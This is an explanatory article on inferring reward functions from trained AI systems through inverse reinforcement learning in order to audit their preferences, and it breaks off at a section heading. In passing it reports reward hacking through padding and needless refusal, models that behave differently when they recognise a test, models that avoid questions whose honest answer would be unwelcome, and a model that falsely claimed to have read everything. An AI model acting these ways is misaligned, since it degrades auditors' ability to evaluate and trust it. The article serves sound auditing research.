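# Inferring Reward Functions from AI Systems to Understand, Predict and Audit Their Preferences

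## What it means to infer a reward function from an AI system

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take, with higher numbers for better actions. Engineers normally choose a reward function and then train a system to score well on it. Some researchers now work in reverse, collecting examples of a trained AI system's behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain them if the system were pursuing it. This inferred reward describes the system's preferences in a form that an auditor can compare with the developers' intentions and use to predict the system's future behaviour.

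The technique behind this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which engineers in robotics and control theory have long used to work out an expert's goals from how the expert acts. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies IRL to language models and describes this use as novel.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. The rule is usually probabilistic, so π(y | x) denotes the probability that the system takes action y in situation x. There are two ways to apply this definition to a language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the new situation is the text with that token added. *The Alignment Auditor*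 (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole prompt as x and the whole reply as y, which makes each exchange a single decision. The single-decision version is simpler and is enough for most purposes here.

Take a chat model that can respond to any question in one of three ways. It can answer directly. It can give the same answer padded out with restatements, caveats and lists. Or it can refuse. Its developers want direct answers to harmless questions and refusals of dangerous ones, and they never want padding. The policy of this model is a set of three probabilities for each prompt, and a reward function R(x, y) is a set of three scores for each prompt. The prompt has to be in there. A refusal is right for one question and wrong for another, and a function that scored the reply alone would give the same refusal the same score both times. (Bou and colleagues do define their reward on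 the reply alone. They mostly study toxic language, where one can usually judge a reply without its prompt.)

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function. The system tries actions and receives scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In a task with many steps, the algorithm maximises the total reward, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Conversation has no natural score as a board game does, so Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision problem with its reward function missing.

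Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the missing piece. People compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. The reward model stands in for human judgement and has errors of its own, so developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write the standard objective in this form:

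maximise over π:  E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. In the second, π₀ is the baseline model, the version before this round of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the baseline's. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the new model's replies, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. A large β keeps the model close to the baseline. When β is small, training shifts the model toward the highest-scoring replies, even where the reward model is wrong.

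This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. The solution multiplies each baseline probability by exp(R(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the chat model, training therefore multiplies the odds of a padded answer over a direct one by a factor that depends only on the difference between their scores, divided by β. A baseline model that already padded heavily will go on padding even if the reward model's scores don't depend on length. Heavy padding in the finished model therefore does not by itself show that training rewarded it, and the change in padding from the baseline is better evidence.

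### Inverse reinforcement learning with the AI as the observed party

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They proposed using it for apprenticeship, where a machine acquires a skill by working out what a skilled performer is trying to achieve, and for finding out what reward function a "natural system" is optimising. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy, which has affected IRL ever since. In the extreme case, a function that gives every action the same score makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour without explaining it. Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose, among the functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy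 as sharply as possible from its alternatives.

No one can observe a reward directly in behaviour, so the inference also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Joar Skalse calls this assumption the behavioural model in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). Ng and Russell assumed optimal choice. Under the exponential formula above, better replies are more likely, but worse ones still occur. A system that optimises nothing in particular fits neither assumption, a problem serious enough to need separate treatment.

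Usually, a person demonstrates a task or compares two replies, an algorithm infers what that person values, and a machine then optimises the result. The review by Sun and van der Schaar follows this approach, using human data to build a reward model and the reward model to improve a language model. Joselowitz et al. instead treated a model that had already gone through RLHF as the "expert", took its replies as demonstrations, and tried to recover the reward that had shaped it. Beigi et al. and Bou et al. do the same, with the baseline model's replies for contrast. The term "expert" is inherited and does not imply that the model's replies are good; they may, for example, be padded.

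Inferring a reward function from an AI system instead of a human changes both the data available and the standard of success. Someone studying human drivers is limited to recorded journeys, whereas someone studying a language model can give it the same prompt a thousand times and run that prompt on the baseline too. When the aim is to teach a machine to drive, a good algorithm filters out the demonstrator's bad habits as noise, but an auditor is looking for those habits. An inferred reward that left out the chat model's tendency to pad its answers would be useless to the auditor, however sensible it looked as an objective.

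### Training reward, inferred reward and internal goal

The reward function inferred from a system's behaviour, the reward the system was trained on and what the system wants are different things, but they are easily confused. The training reward is the score that developers used in training, which they have as code or as a reward model. The inferred reward is a function that an observer fits to the system's behaviour afterwards. An internal goal, if there is one, is something in the network's own computation that represents a target and steers the system's actions towards it. The developers' intention is a fourth thing, because the training reward is only their attempt to write it down.

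The reward function that best explains a system's behaviour can differ from the one used to train it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a software agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still navigated the mazes competently, but it went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. Although the training reward was for reaching the cheese, the reward that best fits the agent's behaviour in the new mazes is for reaching the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this inferred reward the behavioural objective. They propose to infer it by weighing each candidate reward by how probable it makes the agent's observed path, which is effectively inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

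An observer who had watched only the training mazes could not have known whether the agent was seeking the cheese or the corner, because the two were always in the same place. Even the new mazes leave some doubt. In a companion experiment with a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, the agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "head for the tall wall at the end", and the researchers needed further tests before they could favour the first.

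Neither reward function describes what is inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network from the same line of work, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" predicted the network's choice correctly 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. So whether the network goes for the cheese or the corner depends in part on the maze's layout.

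The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a small grid of activations. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, the researchers overwrote them with values from a different maze. The most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same spot. Setting a single one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, without any retraining.

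The training reward for this network depends only on the cheese, but a reward function fitted to its behaviour needs both the cheese and the corner, with a balance that shifts with distance. The network also contains a representation of the cheese that steers it on some occasions but not others, and Mini and colleagues found signs of further cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not located. It would be hard to infer the training reward, the fitted reward or the internal mechanisms from the other two. An agent may not have a single internal goal. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues report that the part of the agent that chooses moves and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies for the coin.

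The same applies to the chat model, whose training reward may have given extra points for length. An observer may infer a reward function that scores padded answers above direct ones. The network may contain a feature that tracks thoroughness and makes replies more thorough, or it may have learned only a pattern of phrasing, without anything that deserves to be called a goal. The observer could infer the same reward function in either case.

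### Reasons for wanting an inferred reward, and a reservation

The simplest reason to infer a reward function is that it compresses a system's behavior into something a developer can check. Nobody can compare ten thousand conversations with a design brief, but a short list of weights is manageable. Bou and colleagues produce such a list by fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the reply. If the brief said to avoid padding and the weight on padding is positive, the developer has a discrepancy to investigate. How readable the list is depends entirely on the features used.

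A reward function can also predict behaviour in new cases. A log of past replies has no entry for a prompt that nobody has tried, but a reward function and a behavioural model together give a probability for every possible reply to it. These predictions can be wrong even when the reward function fits the observed behaviour. In the mouse example, "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" fit the training mazes equally well, but only "reach the corner" correctly predicts the mouse's route through a new maze.

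Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on its training reward by means its designers did not intend. Beigi and colleagues test their method on two well-documented forms, padding and needless refusal. They assume no access to the reward model or the training logs, only the ability to draw samples from the trained model and its baseline. That would suit an outside auditor, unless the developer releases only the finished model and not the baseline. Beigi and colleagues also say that the inferred reward does not have to match the exact training reward, so long as it faithfully explains how behaviour shifted. This is reasonable, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but it limits the finding. The comparison can show that training pushed the chat model towards padding, though calling that a hack still requires knowing what the developers intended.

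The most ambitious reason to infer a reward function is to explain why a system acts as it does. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using IRL to study RLHF systems because the reward they learn from is so opaque. Joselowitz and colleagues go further and argue that research on model architectures does not explicitly reveal the incentives that shape behaviour. The maze study complicates that view, since Mini and colleagues found something very like a goal in a network's activations. However, the network was small, and they already knew that cheese was a likely goal. Researchers studying a large language model don't know in advance which goals to look for, and an inferred reward might suggest some. Bou and colleagues claim only that their audit complements the study of outputs and activations, and the evidence supports this better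 than the stronger claim.

Skalse is more doubtful, at least about his own work. He writes that his research agenda "does not help with interpretability or inner alignment", except that it may help researchers decide which circuits to look for in a network. Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Outer alignment, the problem his theory addresses, is whether that objective was the right one. He thinks it plausible that the inner problem is the bigger one. He was writing about learning what people want, not reviewing attempts to infer the preferences of AI systems, but those attempts rest on the same mathematics. A theorem that relates reward functions to policies holds whatever mechanism produces the policy, so it cannot identify the mechanism.

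How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. It can summarise and predict behaviour without having a counterpart inside the network. Skalse defends his own theory in a similar way, arguing that game theory helps us understand conflicts between parties who never calculate an equilibrium, and that a theory of reward optimisation may be informative about systems that do not explicitly optimise a reward. The exception he allows may also be more useful than he suggests. If the chat model's inferred reward turns out to depend on length and hardly at all on caveats, a researcher can search the activations for a representation of length and overwrite it to see whether the padding stops, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. Until someone has done that, the inference supports only the claim that the model acts as if it valued padding.

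## Choosing and collecting the behaviour to be explained

An inferred reward can explain only the collected behaviour, so the choice of data limits what an audit can find. The first decision is how much of the system's behaviour to explain.

### The whole behaviour or the change from a baseline

An observer can try to explain everything a target system does, or only how it differs from its baseline model. To explain everything, the observer collects the target system's replies and looks for a reward that makes them likely. This reward has to account for every regularity in the replies, including grammar and habits learned in pretraining, so the few preferences an auditor cares about may be hard to find.

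To explain the difference between the two models, researchers send both the same prompts and look for what distinguishes their replies. Bou and colleagues collected one reply from each model per prompt, using a public set of about 99,000 text openings. Beigi and colleagues put one reply from the trained model among several from the baseline and fit a reward that distinguishes it from the others. Behaviour that is equally common in both models doesn't help to make this distinction, so the reward captures only what the training stage added.

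Comparing a model's behaviour before and after RLHF misses habits that RLHF left unchanged. Suppose the chat model padded 60% of its answers both before and after RLHF, while its refusal rate for dangerous requests rose from 20% to 90%. The reward function inferred from this comparison would reward refusing dangerous requests but not padding. It would correctly describe what RLHF did, but leave out the habit that users will notice most.

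*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* followed eight training runs, which combined two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training algorithms. Its fits at successive checkpoints suggest that the starting model influenced the final balance of values more than the feedback or the algorithm did. A comparison of each model before and after training would miss that influence. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, so an observer who used a later checkpoint as the baseline would also miss most of the change.

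Auditors often have no baseline to compare with. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers without access to the versions from before fine-tuning, and acknowledge that they cannot tell which preferences came from which stage of training. An auditor who has both models should report how often each one pads, along with the difference.

### Free replies, forced choices and actions with costs

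Free replies are the easiest data to collect, since they require only the ability to send prompts. They can also reveal tendencies that nobody thought to ask about. When Wang and colleagues let each of their models write 20 essays on any subject, a labelling model judged 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were among the most common themes. The same models behaved less alike when they had free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. None of this much resembles the informational writing that models mostly do for users, so free replies to open-ended prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use.

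A free reply also doesn't show how likely the model was to answer differently. If the chat model pads an answer, the direct version may have been nearly as likely or very unlikely, and the observer has to repeat the prompt many times to find out. A forced choice fixes the alternatives in advance. It works on closed models because the answer can be a single letter, but the format affects the answers. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the two options and estimated each model's bias towards one position separately from its preferences. In their experiment with questions, six of the 20 models favoured one position strongly enough to choose it at least roughly 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

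Many forced-choice studies only describe the outcomes. A model chooses between, say, saving lives in one country and saving lives in another, but its choice has no effect. Wang and colleagues instead made each model carry out the task it chose, such as answering one of two questions from the website Quora. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. An auditor who only checked the models' answers for flattery would miss this tendency, because the models had avoided the questions that might have prompted flattery.

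Multi-step action also lets the observer attach a price to each option. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a virtual environment of four rooms for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model. One room's letters dealt with subjects the model had said it would like to discuss, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour with previews, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait. Once the model had read four letters, the rooms began to charge for entry in some sessions and to pay for it in others.

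This takes more work than a questionnaire, and the model has to be competent enough to operate the environment, because an observer could easily mistake its failures for preferences. Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stalled in over 95% of test runs, claiming to have read everything, so Tagliabue and Dung halved the length of its sessions.

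The inferred preferences also depend on which actions the observer counts. When models earned coins for entering rooms, some walked in and out of the criticism room without reading anything, and Claude Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins this way in one session. Counting entries would suggest a stronger taste for criticism than counting letters read, and a reward function with a term for coins might explain the behaviour without any taste for criticism.

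### A reply as one action or many

In the rooms, an action is a move or a letter read. With written replies the observer has to choose between the whole-reply and token-by-token framings. Bou and colleagues prefer the whole reply because it avoids assumptions about long-run consequences that often don't matter in a single exchange. Both framings describe the same policy, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

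π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The framings differ in where they place the reward. In the whole-reply framing, the observer assigns the reward to the finished text and assumes that the model in effect compares complete replies. The observer does not need to identify which sentence earned the reward.

In the token version any word can earn a reward, so the observer must also assume how far ahead the model looks. Suppose the chat model finishes its answer and then writes "However". The word might score well in itself or lead to a caveat that scores well. A model that looks one word ahead and a model that looks a paragraph ahead could write the same text under different rewards. But each reply provides hundreds of observations instead of one, and the observer can see where in the reply a preference appears. The token version works best with the probability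 of every token, which a closed model's interface may not provide.

Bou and colleagues generated continuations of only 20 tokens, which is short enough that treating each one as a single action loses little. This assumption fits badly when a model works as an agent, because each command it runs changes the input it receives next. The natural unit for an agent is a single step, such as one command, one purchase or one move between rooms.

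### Prompts that make motives conflict

A carelessly chosen set of prompts has the same problem as the training mazes, where the cheese was always in the corner. If every question in the sample needs a long answer, the observer cannot tell whether the system prefers padding or completeness.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* uses prompts that vary the motives of honesty and kindness separately. Each prompt describes a speaker who must comment on something a listener has made, such as a cake, and gives the speaker's true opinion of it on a scale from one to five stars. The model picks one of eight remarks, four descriptive words and their negations. For a five-star cake, the honest remark is also kind, so the choice reveals little about how the model weighs the two motives. For a one-star cake, the motives conflict, and a model that picks "not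 amazing" over something blunter has given up some honesty to be kind. The prompts also vary whether the model speaks for itself, advises the speaker or judges the scene from outside.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do the same with economic games. In one game, two players each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common project. A contributed token returns less than one token to the player who gave it but more than one to the pair together, and it changes an environmental score. Contributions harm the environment in some scenarios, because if they always helped it, a generous player would make the same choices as one who cared only about the environment.

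Abels and colleagues drew 500 such scenarios for each game, varying the players' starting wealth, the returns, the environmental stakes, the partner's strategy and the number of rounds. They ran 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. The repeats show how much a model's choices vary when nothing has changed, and the single runs cover more situations. Each model therefore played each game 1,400 times under each set of instructions, far more than a human volunteer would complete.

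Sometimes the rival explanation is more mundane than a competing value. To test whether models avoid tedious work, Wang and colleagues offered each model a choice between a batch of items and a batch twice the size. A model that chooses the smaller batch of words to sort may dislike sorting, or it may just favour short outputs. They ran the same test with creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors, and compared the two at equal output length. Models usually chose the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious, and the gap was wider in more capable models. The comparison still depends on how the researchers labelled the tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that models may be responding to some other feature that correlates with the label.

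### What models say and what they choose

Asking a model what it prefers would take much less work. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes prompts that do this by asking the model, in several wordings, to rate an activity from 0 to 100. Economists call the answers to such questions "stated preferences" and distinguish them from "revealed preferences", which are inferred from choices. Several recent studies have compared the two in language models.

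In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios that force a choice between two options. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The average difference between the two probabilities was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gap of 0.37 would arise, for example, if a model endorsed a principle every time and followed it in 63% of scenarios. The gaps varied widely, and GPT-4.1 completely reversed its stated preference on one question about risk, a gap of 1.0.

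Some of this gap arises because the general questions and the scenarios are about different things. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has to choose which of two women he likes. A model could answer that people in general care most about looks and still play a Peter who doesn't, without contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios are also hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference. This seems right, and the figures are better evidence that wording changes answers than that models act against their principles.

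The answers a model is allowed to give also affect the preferences it appears to have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first through abstract comparisons and then through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model always had to pick a side. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the researchers dropped those answers. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because so few firm choices remained. An observer fitting a reward should record and keep neutral answers, because a forced choice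 can turn indifference into an apparent preference.

Tagliabue and Dung's rooms experiment compares the models' stated preferences with what they choose to read. When entering rooms was free, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its stated interests and about two in each of the other rooms. Sonnet 4 devoted 54.7% of its reading to its stated interests, but Sonnet 3.7 devoted only 26%, about what random choice among four rooms would give. When the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost two, Opus 4 still averaged 6.0 letters in its favourite. Paying the models to enter rooms had a stronger effect than charging them. When they received 20 coins for entering the criticism room and two for entering the favourite, Opus 4 read almost equally in both (3.3 and 3.6 letters), while Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read more in the criticism room than in the favourite (4.6 against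 2.5 for Sonnet 4, and 5.8 against 2.3 for Sonnet 3.7).

So what these models said was a fair guide to what they did in two cases out of three, until the rooms had entry prices. The prices were a weak test, though, because a model started with 200 coins, had not been told what they were for, and could read every letter in a room after paying once. There were also only ten sessions per model in each condition.

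A harder test is whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The rankings they fitted predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs. They then told the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

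The models could have done better, because a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also took some account of the prize, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. The most likely interpretation is that the rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes and are of little use for predicting how hard they will work. Other behaviour may be more responsive to the prize. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives it.

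Abels and colleagues found something similar when they gave three AI models 15 questionnaires, some established and some newly designed, on generosity, equality and the environment. The preferences inferred from the answers did not consistently predict the same models' choices in the games, whereas behavioural models fitted to one game partly predicted choices in the others. Auditors who want to know what a system will do when its motives conflict should collect its choices in situations that create such conflicts.

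### When the system recognises a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves under observation as it does elsewhere. If it recognises some prompts as tests and answers those differently, the sample is a mixture. With q as the share of prompts it recognises,

observed rate = q · (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) · (rate otherwise)

Suppose the chat model pads 60% of its answers in ordinary use but only 20% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of the auditor's prompts. The auditor will record 40%. Sending ten times as many prompts will make that figure more precise but no closer to 60%. If the auditor then compares the model with a baseline that also pads 60% of its answers but never recognises a test, they will conclude that training discouraged padding, even though the rate in ordinary use has not changed.

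Wang and colleagues cite three 2025 studies as evidence that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot runs, Opus 4 often suggested that the rooms were a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It stopped doing so in the main experiment. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that this was due to the tone of the letters, because direct challenges to the model's values seemed to arouse the most suspicion. If they are right, the bias from test recognition will be worst on the prompts that matter most to a safety auditor. The model may also have recognised the test in the main experiment without mentioning it.

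Wang and colleagues offer two reasons to worry less about their own results: their models had to do the tasks they chose, and most of the choices had no obviously correct answer. The second reason is stronger, since a model seems to have little to gain in an evaluator's eyes by preferring metaphors to temperature conversions. They also report that models avoid questions that carry a risk of harm. A model under observation has a much more plausible motive for that preference, and having to answer the question it chooses doesn't remove the motive.

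An auditor can reduce the problem by using prompts that resemble real requests and by flagging every transcript in which the model mentions a test. Forced choices are especially prone to the problem, because a prompt that offers two tasks and asks for a letter looks like an experiment whatever the tasks are. The most direct check is to compare the sample with records of ordinary use, which developers may have but outside auditors usually don't.

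## Fitting a reward function to the behaviour

Ng and Russell's behavioural model, optimal choice, does not suit a chat model. Suppose the trained chat model answers a harmless question directly 30% of the time, pads its answer 60% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If it always chose the reply with the highest reward, its replies could vary like this only if all three had the same reward, so an observer who assumed optimal choice would have to score them equally. The observer needs a behavioural model that allows for replies with lower rewards, and the three main fitting methods each use a different one.

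Suppose also that the baseline, before RLHF, answered the same question directly 50% of the time, padded its answer 30% and refused 20%.

### Maximum margin

Maximum margin methods assume only that the observed policy earns more reward on average than other policies would. They don't specify how probable each reply should be. The observer picks a feature map φ, which turns each reply into a list of numbers, such as its length or number of caveats. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, R(y) = w · φ(y), and the average reward of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of its average features. In a task with many steps, μ(π) adds up the features of every step, usually with a discount for later ones.

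Joselowitz and colleagues give the textbook requirement on the weights as

w · μ(π_E) ≥ w · μ(π) + 1  for every other policy π

where π_E is the observed or "expert" policy. The 1 is the margin. Its size is arbitrary, because doubling the weights doubles every gap, so in practice the observer limits the length of w and looks for the weights that make the gap as large as possible. Ng and Russell's all-equal reward fails this requirement, since it gives every policy the same average.

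The algorithm can't compare the observed policy with every other policy, so it builds up a set of alternatives. It starts with a random policy and finds the weights that best separate the observed policy from it. Then it generates a policy that does well under those weights, adds it to the set and looks for new weights. It stops when the latest alternative earns almost as much reward as the observed policy. At that point, pursuing the inferred reward produces behaviour with roughly the same average features as the observed behaviour.

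For the chat model, the simplest feature map has three entries, which record whether a reply is direct, padded or a refusal. The average features are then the probabilities of each kind of reply. With the baseline as the only rival, the model's probabilities differ from the baseline's by −0.2 for direct answers, +0.3 for padding and −0.1 for refusals. The weight vector of length one that makes the gap largest points in the same direction as this difference, with entries of −0.53 for direct answers, +0.80 for padding and −0.27 for refusals.

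The observer would conclude that training favoured padding, which seems right, but also that it favoured refusals over direct answers. The second conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Direct answers fell by 20 points and refusals by only 10, but refusals were already rarer, so they lost half their share while direct answers lost 40% of theirs. A method that uses ratios ranks refusals last.

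### Paired choices

The Bradley–Terry model, also known as the logistic model of paired choices, assumes more. It gives an exact probability that a system will choose reply a over reply b:

P(a over b) = exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))]

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of zero, the system is equally likely to choose either option. With a gap of 1 it chooses option a 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. The gap can also be calculated from the probability P of choosing a, because it equals the logarithm of the odds, log[P / (1 − P)]. To fit the model, the observer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected).

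In this model, gaps add up across pairs. If a beats b by a gap of 1 and b beats c by 1, then a must beat c by 2, which means a is chosen over c 88% of the time. The model can also account for the position bias that Wang and colleagues found in forced choices. For a bias of 76%, the observer adds a constant of about 1.15 to the gap whenever option a is in the favoured position.

Forced choices fit this model naturally. With free replies, the observer has to construct the pairs, and the inferred reward gap depends on how they are constructed. Padded answers are twice as common as direct ones among the trained model's own replies, which gives a gap of log 2, or 0.69. That figure describes the trained model's behaviour as a whole. To describe how that behaviour differs from the baseline's, the observer can pair each reply from the trained model with one from the baseline and count the trained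 model's reply as the winner.

Out of 1,000 such pairs, about 300 will have a padded reply from the trained model and a direct answer from the baseline (0.6 × 0.5). About 90 will have the reverse (0.3 × 0.3). The odds favour padding by 300 to 90, and their logarithm is 1.20. The gap is larger than 0.69 because training also had to overcome the baseline's tendency to answer directly.

### Maximum entropy and the log-probability ratio

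Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Maximum entropy IRL looks for the policy that matches the observed averages while assuming as little as possible beyond them. When there is a baseline, assuming little means staying close to it, and the result is the exponential formula that also solves the RLHF objective. Beigi and colleagues use it as their behavioural model:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

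The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible reply to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

A short derivation shows why this policy is the best one under the RLHF objective. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting that in place of R in the objective gives, for any policy π,

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

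The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*.

Training goes from the reward to the policy. An observer who already has the policy can go the other way:

R(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The inferred reward of a reply is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The constant cancels when the observer compares two replies to the same prompt, but not when the replies answer different prompts. The observer therefore cannot use the formula to tell whether training rewarded padding more on a cookery question than on a tax question.

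With the constant set to zero, the chat model's figures are these:

| Reply | Baseline | Trained | Ratio | Reward if β = 1 | Reward if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

The padded reply's reward is 1.20 higher than the direct one's if β is 1, but only 0.12 higher if β is 0.1. The behaviour is identical in both cases, because a smaller difference in reward can produce the same change in behaviour when the penalty for leaving the baseline is weaker. An observer who doesn't know β can rank the replies and compare the gaps between their rewards, but cannot tell a strong incentive from a weak penalty.

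This matters when an auditor compares models. Joselowitz and colleagues trained one model with a starting penalty of 0.035 and the other with 0.1. If both models had shifted by the same ratio, and the penalties had stayed at those values, the reward gap behind the shift would have been almost three times as large in the second model. Beigi and colleagues include β in their formula for the policy but drop it later in the derivation, so their method fits a score equal to R/β.

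A more practical difficulty is that the log ratio is hard to estimate for rare replies. Suppose the trained model never refused in 1,000 samples. Its true refusal rate could be 0.3% or one in a million. With a baseline rate of 20%, the log ratio would be about −4.2 in the first case and −12.2 in the second. The observer would know that training discouraged refusals, but have little idea how strongly.

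### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

The same log ratio appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training a language model on human comparisons. DPO, presented in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023), does not need the separate reward model or the reinforcement learning of standard RLHF. In a lecture on DPO, Lambert divides the derivation into four steps: solve the RLHF objective for its best policy, rewrite the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, put that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, and read off the loss.

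The step that makes this work is a cancellation. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which disappears from the gap. The probability that a person prefers a to b then depends only on

β · log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β · log[π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)]

DPO trains the language model to maximise the probability that this formula assigns to the recorded human choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains implicit in the loss, because the loss includes the reference model π₀.

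DPO trains a policy on human preferences using the log ratio between its probabilities and those of a reference model. An auditor with access to both models' token probabilities can use the same ratio to compute a finished policy's implicit reward for a reply, without fitting anything. Summing the log ratios of the reply's tokens gives the reward, up to the scale factor β and a constant that depends only on the prompt.

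Unfortunately, this works for any two models that can produce the same replies. Suppose the developers had never used a reward and had instead fine-tuned the chat model to copy transcripts from long-winded customer service staff. The log ratio would still give padding a positive reward, and the chat model would still be exactly optimal for that reward. A perfect fit therefore isn't evidence that a developer trained the model on a reward, or that the model pursues one.

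*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, which researchers usually describe as pure imitation, is equivalent to a form of IRL called inverse soft-Q learning under standard assumptions about token-by-token generation. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts. The paper extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities, measured against a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning.

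A high token score of this kind may not mean that the model prefers that token. According to *Beyond Imitation*, a token's log-probability combines the reward for that token with the change in the reward the model can expect from there on. Over a whole reply, these changes cancel except at the two ends, but they can dominate the score of any one token. If the chat model usually opens its padding with "In summary", most of the advantage of a padded reply may appear at the word "In", because the baseline would also have padded after starting that way.

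### Contrastive fitting without the normalising constant

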